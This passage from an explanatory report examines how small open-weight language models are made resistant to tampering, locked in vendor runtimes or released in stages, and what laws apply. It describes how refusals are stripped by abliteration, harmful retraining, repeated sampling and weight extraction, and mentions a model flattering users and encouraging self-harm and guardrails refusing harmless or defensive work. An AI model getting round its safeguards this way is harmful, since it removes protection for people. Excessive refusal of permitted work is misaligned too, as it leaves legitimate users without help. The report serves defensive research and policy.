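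The retraining in these tests may have been too mild to show how well the defences would resist a determined user. Kuo and colleagues also retrained a Booster-protected Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave harmful answers 72% of the time, compared with 8.8% in the *AntiDote* experiments. The two papers used different training data and test questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if a stronger attack can weaken the second-best defence in the table this much, AntiDote's 5.9% needs an independent test with the same attack.

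AntiDote did slightly worse than Booster and TAR against prompts that bury a harmful request among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues think this is because the model's internal activity looks normal with these prompts, and the adversary learned its attacks from that activity.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Defences such as TAR assume that an attacker will retrain the model, but abliteration suppresses a model's refusals without any training. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration greatly increased harmful answers from most of the models they tested, including ones with safeguards against retraining.

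They responded with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds the tampering to the training. At each step, the software makes a tampered copy of the model and calculates H, the copy's average surprise at the words of harmful answers. In technical terms, H is the cross-entropy. The model then trains to minimise

−a log H + b × (surprise at safe text)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The first term falls as H rises, so the tampered copy becomes less and less likely to write the harmful answers. The logarithm means that doubling H always earns the same reward, which stops the model from ruining itself in pursuit of ever larger values. The second term preserves normal behaviour in the untampered model.

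The table gives results for Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. SEAM is a safeguard designed so that harmful retraining damages the model's general abilities.

| Existing safeguard | Harmful after abliteration | Same, with ART | Harmless requests refused | Same, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

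ART makes a real difference, but a tampered model that still answers half of all harmful requests isn't safe, and a user who is refused can ask again. On its own, ART also made the model refuse about one in nine harmless instructions. As with filters, these refusals give honest users a reason to look for a version without ART.

The protection is specific to the kind of tampering used in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut harmful answers after abliteration from 99% to 65%, but left them at 77% after harmful retraining. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result, but the model still answered 67% of harmful requests after abliteration and 43% after harmful retraining.

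The results also vary widely between experiments. After abliteration, a TAR-protected Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 26% of requests in one experiment and 83% in another that used the same base model and source of requests. The training settings probably differed. In the first experiment, TAR also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68% to 47%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will remain weak as long as they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The safety gap experiments also suggest this.

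### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text a model is first trained on, to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. A model never trained on that material has no hidden knowledge of it for tampering to expose. A user who wants to add that knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it, which is harder than undoing a refusal.

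The safety gap experiments calculate dangerous capability as compliance times accuracy. Refusal training lowers compliance, while data filtering lowers accuracy. Suppose tampering raises a model's compliance to 95%. With 80% accuracy on a dangerous subject, the model would score 0.76. If filtering had cut its guess-corrected accuracy to 10%, it would score 0.095.

The filtering has to happen before the model is trained, so only a developer who trains from scratch can do it. Like any filter, it will miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose a collection has a billion documents and 10,000 of them contain dangerous details. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would leave 500 dangerous documents and discard about 10 million harmless ones. The remaining dangerous documents matter because a model may learn a fact from only a few copies.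 The discarded harmless ones would probably be mostly about neighbouring subjects, such as legitimate biology, and the model could be worse at those. But removing them doesn't cause wrongful refusals, so users have less reason to look for an unfiltered version.

Filtering suits dangers that depend on rare technical facts. It does little about fraud or propaganda, because phishing requires only the ability to write a convincing email, which a developer couldn't remove without making the model useless.

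### Missing knowledge and repeated draws

A user who controls sampling should find it much harder to get around missing knowledge than a trained refusal. If a model knows the answer and complies 1% of the time, the user has an even chance of getting the answer within 69 samples, and will recognise it immediately because it isn't a refusal.

Now suppose the model always complies but doesn't know five details that the answer needs, and has a one in ten chance of guessing each. It will get all five right once in 100,000 draws on average, so a user would need about 69,000 draws for an even chance of getting a correct answer. At 300 tokens per answer and the 20 tokens a second that Willison measured, generating them would take about 12 days. The bigger difficulty is that nearly all of the answers would be wrong, and the user would have to work out which one was right.

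A computer can run thousands of candidate programs and keep the ones that work, so repeated sampling might make up for some missing knowledge of malware. Testing a candidate laboratory method, however, takes equipment, materials and time, and each failed attempt uses up more of them. Data filtering therefore offers more protection against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks. The model's guesses may also be right more than one time in ten if it can infer a missing detail from related facts that the filter left in.

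None of this helps if the user supplies the missing information, as in the retrieval experiments that Li cites. A filtered model with strong general skills could explain a dangerous document that a user pasted in, or help adapt its instructions. The model's only remaining internal barrier would be its trained refusal, which the same user can weaken.

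## Run the model where the user cannot change the software

Users can edit published weights, so a safeguard in them has to survive editing. A vendor can instead ship the model inside an operating system or browser, in a locked runtime, whose code and weights the user cannot readily read or change. The model runs on the user's device and works without a connection, but the vendor's software loads the weights, picks the tokens and applies the filters. The aim is to limit the user to about as much control as a customer of a hosted service has.

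### Apple's Foundation Models framework

In June 2026, Apple announced two new models for its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apps reach the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface built into Apple's operating systems.

The app's developer controls the sampler settings. Apple's *GenerationOptions* documentation lists a sampling mode, a temperature and a maximum answer length. If the developer leaves a setting blank, the model supplies a value, which may change with any update. Users see these settings only if the developer shows them. But Apple's *Foundation Models updates* page lists a Python toolkit, released in March 2026, for calling the on-device model. Anyone who can write a short script on a supported Mac can therefore control the settings as a developer would.

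Apple supplies the safety filters, which it calls guardrails and describes in the talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). The guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the app's instructions and tool calls, and then check the output in case a harmful prompt got past the first check. The talk gives no figures for recall or false positives. Apple also asks developers to add their own protections, such as safety instructions, a list of banned keywords or a separate classifier.

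An app can relax the guardrails with a single setting. Apple intends this setting for jobs such as summarising news, where the source text may describe violence. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee recommends it as a way "to turn the guardrails off". The setting applies only to plain-text output, so the default guardrails stay on when an app asks for output that fits a schema.

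That exception caused trouble for the developer of a snooker app, who describes it in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The guardrails blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional player, presumably because of his surname. With the relaxed setting, the model answered correctly in plain text, but the guardrails still blocked the structured output the developer needed to display a player card.

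Relaxing the guardrails doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app stopped getting guardrail errors, but the model often refused to summarise an article. A person who wrote an app for a harmful purpose could therefore switch off the guardrails for plain text, but they could not train away the model's refusals. They could still try to get around those refusals by rephrasing a request or sampling many answers.

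The framework also limits how much text the model can handle. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer gives the limit as about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, for the prompt and answer together. A user who wanted to supply knowledge the model lacks could therefore paste in only a short document.

### Updates and Apple's adapter toolkit

Apple replaces the model through operating system updates. Its *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists three versions so far, for systems 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. The February 2026 update also changed the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests. A safety fix can reach every device that installs the update, whereas a publisher of open weights cannot correct the copies people already have.

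Mistakes spread in the same way. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, one developer reports that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests. In *Foundation Models*, a thread about refused health prompts, another developer reports that the same journaling app worked on iOS 26 but met constant refusals on the test version of iOS 27. These reports don't give a typical refusal rate, because people post on such forums when something has gone wrong. But developers can do little about such a change. Apps cannot keep an older model, and Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers before that model disappears.

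Under system 26, Apple's lock had a large exception. Members of its developer programme could download a toolkit containing the model's files and run the model or train an adapter on a Mac or Linux machine. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, about 160 MB here, that changes how a model behaves. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, developers had to accept the toolkit's terms but needed special permission only to distribute an adapter in an app. The toolkit included Python code for generating text, so these developers had something close to an open-weight model, protected mainly by a contract.

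Apple has since closed this route for new models. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a short forum exchange, Apple says, without giving a reason, that it no longer supports adapters as of system 27. Developers' existing copies of the toolkit still contain the older model.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome and on Android

Google gives web pages less control over sampling than Apple gives apps. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) describes how pages and browser extensions can send requests to Gemini Nano, a small model that runs inside Chrome on a computer. By default, a page cannot set the temperature or top-k. Google's stated reason is that the same values have different effects on different models. A trial in Chrome 148 lets pages choose a named mode instead, such as "most-predictable".

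Extensions can still set top-k and temperature, within limits. Google lists a default top-k of 3 and a maximum of 128, and a default temperature of 1 and a maximum of 2. Users can write their own extensions, so they can get some control of the sampler here too. The limits would still help a developer add a decoding constraint, because the developer could calibrate it over a known range of settings.

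Chrome downloads and updates the model. Google says the computer needs at least 22 GB of free storage and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory. Chrome on Android doesn't yet support the interface. Android apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore, an operating system service that manages the model for them. The blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API* predicts that Chrome on Android will also use AICore.

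| | Apple's on-device model | Gemini Nano in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes prompts | App and user | Page, extension and user |
| Who sets the sampler | App | Extension, within limits; page, by named mode in a trial |
| Who controls the runtime | Apple | Google |
| How the model changes | System update | Browser update |

The blog post also explains that the code that runs Gemini Nano is closed-source and not part of Chromium, the public source code behind Chrome. A browser built from that public code never downloads the model, however powerful the computer is.

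Closed-source software makes tampering harder, but it offers weak protection on a computer whose owner controls everything else. The software has to load the weights into memory to use them, and the owner can inspect that memory. Protecting the weights from the owner requires hardware support.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs approved programs in memory that the rest of the device cannot read. Phones have long used such environments to guard payment details and fingerprints. One could protect a language model as follows:

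1. The vendor encrypts the weights before sending them. The file on the user's device is unreadable without a key.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the hardware.
3. The vendor's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read. The chip can store the key, so later sessions can work offline.
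4. The protected program decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The ordinary operating system can't read them there, even if the user has full control of that system.
5. The user's prompt goes in. The program computes the logits, applies the decoding constraint and draws each token. Only the approved text comes out.

The fifth step stops the user from running the model without the constraint. With access to the logits, the user could apply their own sampler outside the program, and with the weights, they could run the model in a different runtime. The chip must also refuse to run older approved versions of the program, so that a user can't go back to one with a known flaw.

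A protected runtime can also limit how many times a user draws an answer to the same request. If each draw has a 1% chance of being harmful, a limit of ten draws keeps the chance of getting at least one harmful answer to about 10%. The program would have to recognise rephrased versions of a request, or the user could get around the limit by changing a few words. A protected runtime can't correct a weak filter, and a jailbreak that gets past the approved software works just as well inside protected memory.

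### Memory, speed and hardware attacks

The main practical difficulty is the model's size. Manufacturers designed these environments for small secrets, and a phone often has far less protected memory than a language model needs. At four bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 GB.

Suppose a phone reads ordinary memory at 50 GB a second and decrypts data at 2 GB a second. Without protection, reading the model's 1.5 GB of weights for each token takes 30 milliseconds, so the phone can produce about 33 tokens a second. If all the weights fit in protected memory, the phone decrypts them once, which takes 0.75 seconds, and then runs at nearly the same speed. If only 0.5 GB fits, it has to decrypt the other 1 GB for every token, which adds half a second per token. A 300-token answer then takes more than two and a half minutes instead of nine seconds.

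Reserving enough memory avoids the slowdown but leaves less for other apps. A phone could release the memory after each answer, but it would then have to decrypt the weights again for the next one. It could shorten that delay by decrypting later layers while computing earlier ones.

Apple's 20-billion-parameter model saves memory in another way. The phone stores the whole model in flash storage and loads into memory only the parts that suit the current prompt. It selects these parts once per prompt, with occasional changes during the answer, because flash is too slow to swap weights for every token. At four bits per parameter, the full model would take up 10 GB and the largest active part 2 GB. A protected version would need protected memory only for the active part and the text being processed.

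A phone's ordinary operating system normally controls the graphics chip or neural processor that speeds up language models, and the vendor must assume the user controls that operating system. The protected program can run on the main processor alone, which is usually slower, or the manufacturer can build a trusted way for it to use the faster chips. Some designs save memory by protecting only a few of the model's layers, but a user can then copy the exposed layers and try to train replacements for the hidden ones.

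Protected hardware can also fail. Its software may contain bugs, and an attacker may learn secrets from the chip's timing, power use or pattern of memory access. People with laboratory equipment can attack the chip physically. Most users may be far from able to carry out these attacks, but the vendor has to worry about the most skilled owner, because every device holds the same weights. Suppose a model is on 100 million phones and one owner in 10 million can extract it. On average, ten owners would succeed, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If just one of them publishes the file, everyone else has an ordinary open-weight model. The published weights would remain available even after an update fixed the flaw.

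### Keep part of the model on a server

A vendor can split the model between the device and a server. For each token, the device runs some of the layers and sends the resulting hidden state to the server, which holds the remaining layers and the sampler and returns the next token. Someone who steals everything on the device then has only an incomplete model.

The vendor has to choose carefully which part of the model to keep on its server. Suppose the server holds only the output matrix, which turns a hidden state of 2,560 numbers into logits, and returns all the logits for every token. Each row of the matrix has 2,560 unknown numbers, and each token gives the user one linear equation for every row. After 2,560 suitably varied tokens, or about nine answers of 300 tokens, the user could solve for the whole matrix. Returning only the chosen token reveals much less. Keeping several complete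 layers on the server makes a replacement harder to train, but also requires more computation there.

Running the model on a server gives the vendor control it would not have if users downloaded the weights. The vendor can count a user's attempts, change a safety threshold for everyone at once, or cut off an account.

A model split between the user's device and a server can't work offline. If each token requires a 50-millisecond exchange with the server, the model can't exceed 20 tokens a second, and a 300-token answer includes 15 seconds of waiting for the network. The user also loses some privacy, since the hidden states sent to the server can reveal much of the text that produced them. If the vendor shuts the server down, the part on the user's device becomes useless.

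### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers have studied program obfuscation, which could protect a filter without special hardware or a server. It rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. A vendor could combine the model, the sampler and the filter into one program that generates an answer, checks it and returns either the answer or a refusal, then obfuscate that program. Users could run it anywhere and read every byte of it, but ideally they couldn't find where the model's answer passes to the filter.

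Ideal obfuscation would reveal nothing beyond what a user could learn by running the program. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program, because some programs reveal a secret however their code is written. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which one was obfuscated.

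Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this weaker goal if four well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A large quantum computer could solve one of the four. The guarantee also doesn't automatically cover a model and its filter, because it applies only to programs that behave identically, and the filtered model behaves differently from the unfiltered one inside it. A vendor would still need to prove that users couldn't recover the unfiltered model from the obfuscated code.

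If users supplied the random numbers for sampling, they could try different ones until a harmful answer got through. The program could instead derive the numbers from the prompt with a hidden key. The same prompt would then always get the same answer, so users would have to reword the prompt to get a different one.

General-purpose obfuscation is too slow for this for now. A 3-billion-parameter model performs about 3 billion multiplications per token, or 1.5 trillion elementary logic operations if each multiplication takes 500. At one microsecond per obfuscated operation, which is optimistic, a single token would take 17 days. Researchers have run general-purpose obfuscation only on tiny programs. Even a perfect version would preserve the filter's mistakes, including those that the impossibility theorem for filters describes.

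### A lock protects only one copy

The main objection to all of these methods is that someone planning a phishing campaign can download an open model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, instead of using the locked one. Locking a model reduces harm only if the model offers that person something they can't easily get elsewhere.

Apple's and Google's choices both strengthen this objection. Since June 2026, Apple's framework has accepted any language model, and Apple points developers to open-source code for connecting other models that run on the device. The guardrails are a setting of Apple's own model, so an open model in the same app would presumably run without them. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, Google is basing Gemini Nano 4 on Gemma 4. The experiments on value-filtered decoding included Gemma 4 E4B, whose weights anyone can download. Google would then be restricting a model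 closely related to one it has already released.

One reply is that many people use whatever model is already on their phone, so someone who wants to send a cruel message on impulse may give up after a refusal instead of looking for another model. This is plausible, and a built-in model reaches far more people than a downloaded one. But this reasoning hardly applies to organised fraud, where people have the time and a financial motive to look elsewhere. They would also have little reason to choose Apple's small model, since Apple advised developers in the 2025 talk not to rely on the version of that time for code, arithmetic or facts.

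A better reply is that the attacker is often not the device's owner. For example, an assistant that reads email may receive a message with hidden instructions to forward private files. The owner wants the filter to stay on, and the attacker can't make the owner install a different model. A company or parent may also want a filter on a device that someone else uses. The lock is still useful in these cases even though open models are available elsewhere, but the company or parent must also stop the device's user from installing one.

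Vendors can also argue that if a new small model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has, locking it could delay wider access until an open model catches up or someone extracts the weights. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag suggests that the delay might be short, but it would still be useful if defenders used it to fix vulnerable software, for example. The argument depends on the locked model being ahead, so a vendor who makes it should compare its model's dangerous abilities with those of current open models.

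### What users and researchers lose

Keeping the weights from criminals also keeps them from independent researchers, who then can't measure how dangerous the model would be after tampering. That measurement matters if someone later extracts the weights. Researchers also can't look for hidden triggers or train detectors that read the model's hidden states. They can test only the model's answers, and an update may replace the model before they finish. A vendor could reduce this loss by giving selected researchers the weights under contract and keeping old versions available to them, but the vendor would then be choosing who examines its model.

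Users lose the ability to repair or adapt a model on a device they have paid for. One developer reported in Apple's forum that an early test version refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. Apple fixed this in the next test version. But the system 27 model doesn't accept the adapters that developers had trained for system 26.

Some of these restrictions aren't needed for safety. Apple could let an app keep a tested model for a fixed period after an update, unless that model had a serious flaw. It could also extend the relaxed guardrail setting to structured output for apps it had reviewed. The developer of the snooker app would still need Apple's approval to show a player's name, but with an open model they could change the filter themselves.

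## Decide whether and how to release the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change its filters, whether they are building a sports app or planning fraud. Default controls may still be worth including, depending on who uses the model and how hard they will try to bypass those controls.

### Three kinds of user

Some people come across harmful output by accident. A child may ask an innocent question and get a graphic answer, or someone in distress may get advice that makes things worse. These people rarely turn off an inference-time control, because they want it or don't know it exists. The control therefore protects them about as well as it performed in the developer's tests, at least in the languages tested.

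Other people try something dangerous with whatever software they already have. For example, someone angry with a former partner might ask for a threatening message. A default control may stop them at first, but they can rephrase the request or ask again. How much the control helps depends on how patient they are and whether they know that other versions of the model exist.

People who look for an unrestricted version from the start never encounter the default control, so the model's abilities are the only limit on what they can do.

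Removing a model's refusals used to take expertise, which kept this last group small, but that barrier has mostly gone. Users can download a copy that somebody else has already altered (Kim, *The Open-Weight Problem*, 2026). Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News). Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that the work once needed a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

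One person can upload several versions of the same model, and many copies may have hardly any users, so the tenfold rise doesn't mean that ten times as many people use altered models. But someone with a harmful plan needs only one good copy, and there were already plenty in 2024.

People can also move quickly from one group to another. NPR describes a member of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another member recommended software that removes such safeguards automatically.

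Altered copies can also harm people who had no dangerous purpose. Someone might download one because the original refused too many harmless questions, and later have a mental health crisis. The altered model may then encourage a plan that the original would have discouraged. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that this kind of encouragement worried him more than the information itself. This is another reason to keep false refusals low.

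### A release procedure

A developer can decide on release in four steps:

1. **Estimate the danger with the safeguards absent.** Testers remove the filters and tamper with the model, as in the safety gap experiments.
2. **Compare it with models people can already get.** Testers tamper with those models too, and compare each area of danger separately.
3. **Choose how to release it.** The options are full release, staged access and a locked runtime.
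4. **Turn the controls on by default and say what they cover.** The developer publishes the results with the controls on, off and after tampering.

OpenAI followed the first two steps with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release. It delayed the release for more safety tests and retrained the model to do malicious tasks, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and published it. People have since made hundreds of abliterated versions, which those tests were meant to prepare for.

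Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release. The research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, had any published safety test results. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

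Withholding a model, like locking it, helps only if people can't easily get an equivalent. Developers should compare a small model with others that run on the same hardware. An open model with hundreds of billions of parameters may be more capable, but most people can't run it at home, and a company that rents them a server might notice what they are doing. A small model that matches the large one can therefore add to the danger even though its abilities aren't new.

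Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this kind of comparison can rise with each release. Suppose every developer releases a model up to 5% more dangerous than the worst one available. After 20 such releases, the latest model could be about 2.65 times as dangerous as the original. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as never releasing a model that gives a novice working help with a biological weapon.

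### Full release, staged access or a locked runtime

| Option | What people get | What the developer can change later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The weights, to run in any software | Nothing in copies people already have | The developer cannot undo it |
| Staged access | A hosted model first, then weights for selected groups, then weights for everyone | Who has access, until someone leaks the weights | It takes time, and any recipient may leak the file |
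| Locked runtime | A model inside the vendor's software | The filters and the model, through updates | One successful extraction can make the model public |

If the tampered model is little more dangerous in any area than models people can already run at home, full release is sensible. Most new small models in late 2026 probably meet this condition for phishing and propaganda, because Qwen3.8-27B is already available and does much the same work. Withholding another such model would hurt honest users more than it would hurt fraudsters.

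When the comparison is uncertain, staged access gives the developer time to find out more. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a hosted model. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

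A developer could first let customers retrain the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who plans to publish the weights later would usually not want to block hostile training data at this stage, because the aim is to see what people try to do with the model.

Giving the weights to selected outsiders is riskier. If 50 research groups receive them and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. But Casper and colleagues say existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and even a phone model may have billions.

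A locked runtime suits a model that is somewhat more dangerous than the open alternatives. If the model would be disastrous outside that runtime, it should stay on a server, if the developer offers it at all.

A developer can also weaken a worrying ability before releasing the model. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model weakened this way needs the same tampering tests as one trained to refuse, since retraining may restore the ability.

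### What to tell users about the controls

Developers often describe a model's safety with the filters on, which is misleading for anyone who plans to run the weights in other software. For a small model with a token filter, an honest statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

The supplied app filters answers as the model writes them. In tests with English prompts, this cut harmful answers from 16% to 7% but also changed 45% of harmless ones. There are no results for other languages. The filter does not work in other apps, and anyone can switch it off. After being retrained to remove its refusals, the model answered 90% of harmful requests.

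A parent could use this to decide whether the app was good enough for a child, and a company using different software would know to add its own filter. People who defend against fraud can use the figure for the retrained model to judge what to expect. A few readers may learn from the statement that they can remove the filter, but this is hardly a secret, since thousands of altered models are on the main download site.

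### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that resembles this procedure. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will approve downloads separately from access through its website or API, and will test models intended for download with its online filters off.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each area, DeepSeek places a model in one of three levels, which Inc. Russia describes:

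| Level | Model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

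If DeepSeek can't show that margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another model or restrict some abilities.

Judging each area separately is a good idea because a model with average overall scores can still be unusually good at one dangerous task. Testing without the online filters is also right, but the testers need to tamper with the weights too.

The levels would also do little about small models. Nearly all of them are weaker than the largest open models, so they would count as L1 even if they brought a dangerous ability to home computers for the first time. As with gpt-oss, the developer decides whether its own model passes.

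### The industry letter and its critics

Publishers of open weights also have strong arguments. On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Three days later, *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (IT-Online, 2026) listed 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. By 3 August there were more than 270, still without Anthropic.

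The signatories argue that open weights let schools, small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say a ban is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses that a closed company might miss.

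The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. A weakness in a model's refusals mostly puts other people at risk, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install the safer version.

Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and companies that sell closed models have an interest in restricting open ones. The signatories also include Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio and Ollama, two popular programs for running models at home. These companies are well placed to ship safeguards as defaults.

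The July breach at Hugging Face is the signatories' best example of why defenders need open models. After OpenAI's models attacked the company, its staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, said the model's guardrails couldn't identify the company's work as defensive. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which reprints a CNBC story.

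The case shows that a filter's mistakes can do harm in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for models with no safeguards, because Jernite didn't say that anyone had altered GLM 5.2. Closed providers could also have met the need by approving security teams in advance for less restricted access. That would suit a large company better than a small one that providers don't know about until it is under attack.

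Closed models also give defenders some advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A company that can use the closed models has that long to find and fix its security weaknesses before attackers can run similarly capable models themselves.

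The critics mostly want conditions on release. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter tests, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They would add better safeguards, along with protection outside the model, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also want shared standards, since each developer currently decides alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update published weights. But Anthropic and Nvidia both oppose a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

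Both sides accept that developers can't control weights once they are published. They disagree about who should have to prove what before a release. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. That works well when early harm is small and serves as a warning, as it might with spam, but badly for a biological weapon, because the first demonstration could be a catastrophe and the weights would already have spread widely.

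The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes a compromise in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. AI companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation would provide the outside check that Özcan and colleagues want, and the legal protection would give developers a reason to accept it.

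### Sixteen technical problems

Any such evaluation would need better methods than developers have now. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, in five groups:

| Group | Problems | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Whether filtering works for skills such as hacking, where attack and defence overlap |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | How to stop a model from using dangerous text that a user supplies |
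| Tampering tests | 4 | Which changes to a model testers should try when looking for the worst case |
| Staged release | 3 | How much of a model must stay on a server to prevent users from rebuilding it |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to work out which model an altered copy came from |

Progress on tamper resistance might matter less than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of hostile retraining, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it's unclear whether developers can ever build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, or whether the difficulty of finding training data would help.

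Data filtering has also had mixed results. Removing an entire scientific field from the training data seems to give lasting protection, while removing toxic language or a narrow topic does not. One attempt had no useful effect on gpt-oss. These differences are hard to explain because developers rarely say how much data they removed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also supply technical documents to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, unless the model has public weights and a free, open-source licence.

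This exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Few small models come near that threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a 27-billion-parameter model would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 62 trillion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter model after about 560 trillion. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but otherwise the Act doesn't require the developer of a typical small open model to test it for dangerous abilities.

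These duties usually don't apply to people who alter models either. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. Ordinary criminal law still applies to fraud or threats, whatever model the offender used.

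In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could require approval before some models' weights go abroad. The draft mentions training computation of 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Small models fall far below the first two figures, but the draft also covers core technology for models trained on important Chinese data, and those could include smaller models. Public consultation ran until 15 November. Export controls would not affect the copies of Chinese models that people abroad already have.

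The US Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026. According to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an opinion article from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the act aims to increase the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Neither aim would restrict what an American developer publishes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form new AI legislation will take. They think individual states may act first.

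### What licences and hosting sites can enforce

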